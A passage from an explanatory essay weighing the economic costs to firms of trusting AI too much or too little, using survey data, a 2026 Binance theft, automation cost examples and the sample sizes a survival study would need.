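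None of these firms closed or lost its market to a better-calibrated rival. They adapted, mostly by changing how much they used AI rather than giving it up. News reports also miss most small firms that cancel an AI project or suffer from keeping one.

For most firms, AI's effect on profit still seems too small for competition to act on. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, about the same share as before. These are managers' own estimates, and a firm that saves on wages while slowly losing customers might report a gain. But if nearly two thirds of companies can't see any effect, investors will have trouble telling which companies use AI well.

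Rare, large losses are different. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The hackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the AI tool was new and that the other steps didn't need AI.

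If Segal is right, Binance, like Knight Capital, gave an automated system more access than its safeguards justified. But an ordinary tool with the same access might have been just as useful to the thieves, so the loss can't all be blamed on trusting AI. It is too early to tell whether customers will move to exchanges with tighter controls, and they would need a way to identify them.

### The cost of trusting AI too little

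Relying too little on AI also costs money, and the loss is often more predictable. In the checking example, once the AI's error rate falls to 0.2 percent, a firm that still checks every decision wastes about $2.8 million a year, so its rivals can offer lower prices every year. By contrast, the firm with a 2 percent chance of a $300 million accident would be $2 million ahead in 98 years out of 100, even if it had to pay for the whole accident. Investors who compare yearly results will usually punish excessive caution first.

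This applies mainly to models that cut costs every day. When a model is meant to warn of rare danger, ignoring it may cost nothing for years. The insurers who didn't believe AIR's hurricane estimates lost money by doing so only when Andrew struck.

Relying too little on AI can also harm outsiders. If Waymo's safety figures hold up on city streets, a city that keeps Waymo's cars out may have more injuries, and the people who get hurt won't know that a different decision would have spared them. If doctors ignore an accurate sepsis alert because earlier versions gave false alarms, their patients bear the risk. A firm that made AI safer would get little credit for the accidents it prevented.

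### The missing evidence on survival

Testing both sides' predictions would require data that link firms' survival to what each firm delegated to AI, how accurate the system was at that task, and how much the firm still checked the output. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but a firm that drafts e-mails with a chatbot and a firm that lets an agent approve loans would both answer yes.

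Researchers would also need a fair comparison, because larger and better-run firms may adopt AI sooner and are less likely to close anyway. If AI users survived more often, the cause could be AI or just the strength of the firms that adopted it. The best evidence would come from similar firms that gave the same system the same work but oversaw it to different degrees.

Even then, the study would have to be large. If over-reliance raised a firm's yearly chance of closing from 5 to 8 percent, researchers would need about 1,050 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year, by the usual statistical standard. If it raised the chance only to 5.5 percent, they would need about 31,000. Even from a study that large, they would learn little about shared failures if it covered only quiet years.
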